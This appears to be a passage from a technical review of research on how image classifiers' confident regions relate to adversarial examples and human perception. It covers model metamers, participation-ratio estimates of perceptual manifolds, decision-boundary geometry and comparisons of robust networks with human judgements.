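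They attribute much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which does not train a network to use more features once a few predict the label. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on these digits but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, which lacked the pixel.

They then changed the loss by adding a second classifier, trained to predict the class from the outputs that do not affect the label. The reversible network learned to prevent this by moving the class information into its logits, and its error on digits without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. The architecture stayed the same, so the training objective accounts for part of the invariance. A small network trained with cross-entropy would have the same incentive to ignore the digit.

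### Metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can recognise images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. To make each image, which they call a model metamer, they started from white noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those for the photograph. The activations in all later layers then nearly match too, so the network gives both images the same label.

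Participants sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For all ten standard vision networks, participants' accuracy fell from layer to layer and was near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training on labels cannot be the only cause.

Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, while training on random changes of the same size did not. But among the 25 adversarially trained networks that Feather and colleagues compared, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31), so adversarial training seems to help in some way that robustness scores do not measure.

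Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. This fits the second step of the overparameterisation hypothesis, in which networks that agree on photographs disagree on other images. But the networks also differed in design and training, so surplus parameters may not be the reason.

### Measuring a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimensions of a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class. This is the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with confidence above a threshold, usually 90%. They sampled this set by running gradient ascent from uniform random noise, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the confidence passed the threshold.

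Their main measure is the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary appreciably:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of pixel values, and the λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' variations along them are uncorrelated. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5.

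A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of the samples. The second distance is therefore more than twice the first for half the samples in one dimension, but for only about one in a million in twenty dimensions. This measure gives only a lower bound for large d, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d.

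The table gives participation ratios for several networks and for photographs of the same things. The first row is for WRN-28-10, which classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and none under attack. The next three rows are for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text.

| Network and target | Pixel values | Perceptual manifold | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
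| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, types of room | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, a gibberish prompt | 150,528 | over 135,000 | – |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour measure also showed a large gap, with at least 500 dimensions for WRN-28-10 and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. On this view, a network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than people would.

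The comparison with photographs overstates the gap, because the images people would accept are far more varied than the photographs in a dataset. People still see a cat when faint noise covers the photograph, and this noise can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. In the CLIP rows, the sampled region also excludes most ordinary pictures of the thing described, because Salvatore and colleagues required a match score of at least 0.6 and photographs usually score only about 0.3 against a simple prompt.

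### From dimension to distance

If a region extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to any image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre in a D-dimensional image space. They derive the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. The second term covers the other directions, in which the ellipsoid reaches a distance R, the root mean square of its radii, from its centre.

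They spread the radii evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula gives about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 11 for a full-dimensional one. The paper quotes about 500 and 50. The second figure differs because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Calculating the distance to the ellipsoid itself gives about 50. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random images is 512.

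The radii matter as much as the dimension. If they are all close to zero, the formula gives 512 for any d. The radii in the example are unrealistically large, because a full-dimensional ellipsoid of that size would have more than 10²⁵⁰ times the volume of image space. The model therefore shows that a region with many dimensions can be close to everything if it is also very large.

The participation ratio does not measure a region's size. Shrinking all the samples towards their centre leaves it unchanged, and a tiny ball around one photograph has a ratio of 3,072. The ten CIFAR-10 regions also cannot each fill most of image space, because a network cannot assign one image a confidence above 90% for two classes at once.

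*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated how a network's outputs are distributed over the whole input space. In a two-class task, both networks tested gave very negative logits to most unrecognisable images. If a negative logit indicates one class and a positive logit the other, the networks assign most of the space to one class. The regions assigned to two classes can therefore differ enormously in volume even if both extend in nearly every direction.

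### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested the predictions that networks with higher robust accuracy have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and that these manifolds are further from random images. Both trends appeared in 18 CIFAR-10 networks and again on ImageNet. The average squared distance from random images rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones.

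The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, 25 times that of photographs. The table covers four of the networks and includes the few classes with recognisable samples. These classes were among the lowest in dimension.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
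| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | dog, horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | horse, dog, deer |

When the samples had low dimension, they still did not vary in the same ways as photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

The standard network's high participation ratio is due in large part to the noise from which the search started. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples. The same number of samples of unaltered uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the ratio for WRN-28-10 was about 3,060. If the search has to change the noise only slightly before the network is confident, the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variation.

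The short distance still matters because it means that almost any noise image has a neighbour that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. But the distance and the participation ratio are not independent measurements. If small changes to the noise are enough to reach that confidence, the measured dimension will be high, so the sampling method partly guarantees the second prediction.

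### Searches that start from photographs

In the earlier paper *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk, Ganguli and others started from a training photograph of another class instead of from noise. They let it change only within a random subspace, a flat slice of image space with d dimensions. They then searched the slice for an image of the target class and increased d until the search usually reached 50% confidence.

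The method relies on the fact that two random flat objects in a D-dimensional space almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a random line and a random plane almost always meet, while two random lines almost always miss. If random slices of d dimensions are just large enough to meet the region that a network confidently assigns to a class, that region therefore has about D − d dimensions. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so each region had more than 3,000 dimensions.

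This supports the claim that the regions have very many dimensions, but Fort and colleagues found a different relation with robustness. In their study, networks that were more accurate, and those that coped better with corrupted images, had regions of higher dimension. Both findings can be right, because robustness to corruption is not the same as robustness to attack and the two methods measure dimension differently. Together they suggest that high dimension does not always indicate a worse network.

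Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, followed a single region from one photograph towards another. In one example they changed a picture of a goose into a picture of a Scottish terrier while a ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it showed a goose. If Δ is the difference between the target picture and the current one, and g is the gradient of the loss for "goose", each step moves the image by a fraction of

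Δ − (Δ·g / ‖g‖²) g

This is the part of the difference along which a very small step leaves the confidence unchanged. Because the network is curved, a step can still lose some confidence, so a small correction after each step restores it.

The final image looked almost identical to the terrier, and the network was also confident about every image on the straight line between it and the goose. The method worked for every pair among five photographs from different classes. It also worked on an adversarially trained network, although faint traces of the original picture sometimes remained. A near-copy of a terrier inside a goose region is an adversarial example for the terrier, so the result links large regions to adversarial examples without using noise.

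In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the regions around 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each photograph, they found a direction in which the label changed soonest, then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly. In normally trained networks, the changes that switched the label were still hard to see after about 50 directions. The boundary was also close in random directions between these, so adversarial examples fill continuous regions around a photograph. But 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so the result does not establish the dimension of the whole region.

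### One cause for two kinds of error?

Salvatore and colleagues propose that large perceptual manifolds explain why networks are confident about noise and why small changes to an image fool them. A manifold that passes close to every possible image would contain many images of static and come near every photograph. This account attributes that closeness to the network's own manifolds, which training can change, whereas the concentration theorems of 2018 attributed it to the fixed geometry of the inputs.

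The evidence for a single cause is correlational. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and improve robustness separately, and nobody has yet tested whether reducing the dimension by other means improves robustness. One error can also remain when the other is removed. Hein and colleagues' training on noise removed a network's confidence on random noise but not on adversarial examples.

Resistance to small changes also does not ensure that a network's classes match what people see. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their label when the image had changed class. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe an extreme case on MNIST, where a network had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Attackers altered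 digits within that limit so that people read them differently, and the network then agreed with people only 60% of the time.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust ImageNet classifiers with people on images that look more natural than noise. They used a generator to make 1,008 images, each designed so that two of four robust networks would confidently choose different classes, and asked sixty people to choose between the two classes. The networks matched an individual person's choice 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it 85.0–86.8% of the time.

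The low figures partly result from the design. The two networks always disagreed, so exactly one matched each human answer, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Parameters, optimisers and the size of the regions

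A classifier can be confident over large regions of image space without surplus parameters. A linear classifier with two classes is more than 90% confident wherever its score exceeds about 2.2. However few weights the classifier has, that condition limits only one direction in that space and leaves all the others unrestricted.

More parameters could still enlarge the regions, but the existing comparisons do not isolate this effect. The 18 networks tested by Salvatore and colleagues differed in both training and design. Fort and colleagues varied width along with many other properties, but their general finding was that higher dimension is associated with better performance. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture did, but they compared ordinary and adversarial training, which use different training images,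 so the result does not isolate the effect of SGD.

The four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their images allow a rough comparison of size and optimiser. The smallest, a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million parameters, was trained with SGD. The other three had 87 to 198 million parameters and were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. When the networks disagreed, people sided with each about half the time, so neither the smaller network nor the larger ones were clearly closer to human judgement. The networks also differed in architecture and length of training, which could have hidden an effect of size or optimiser.
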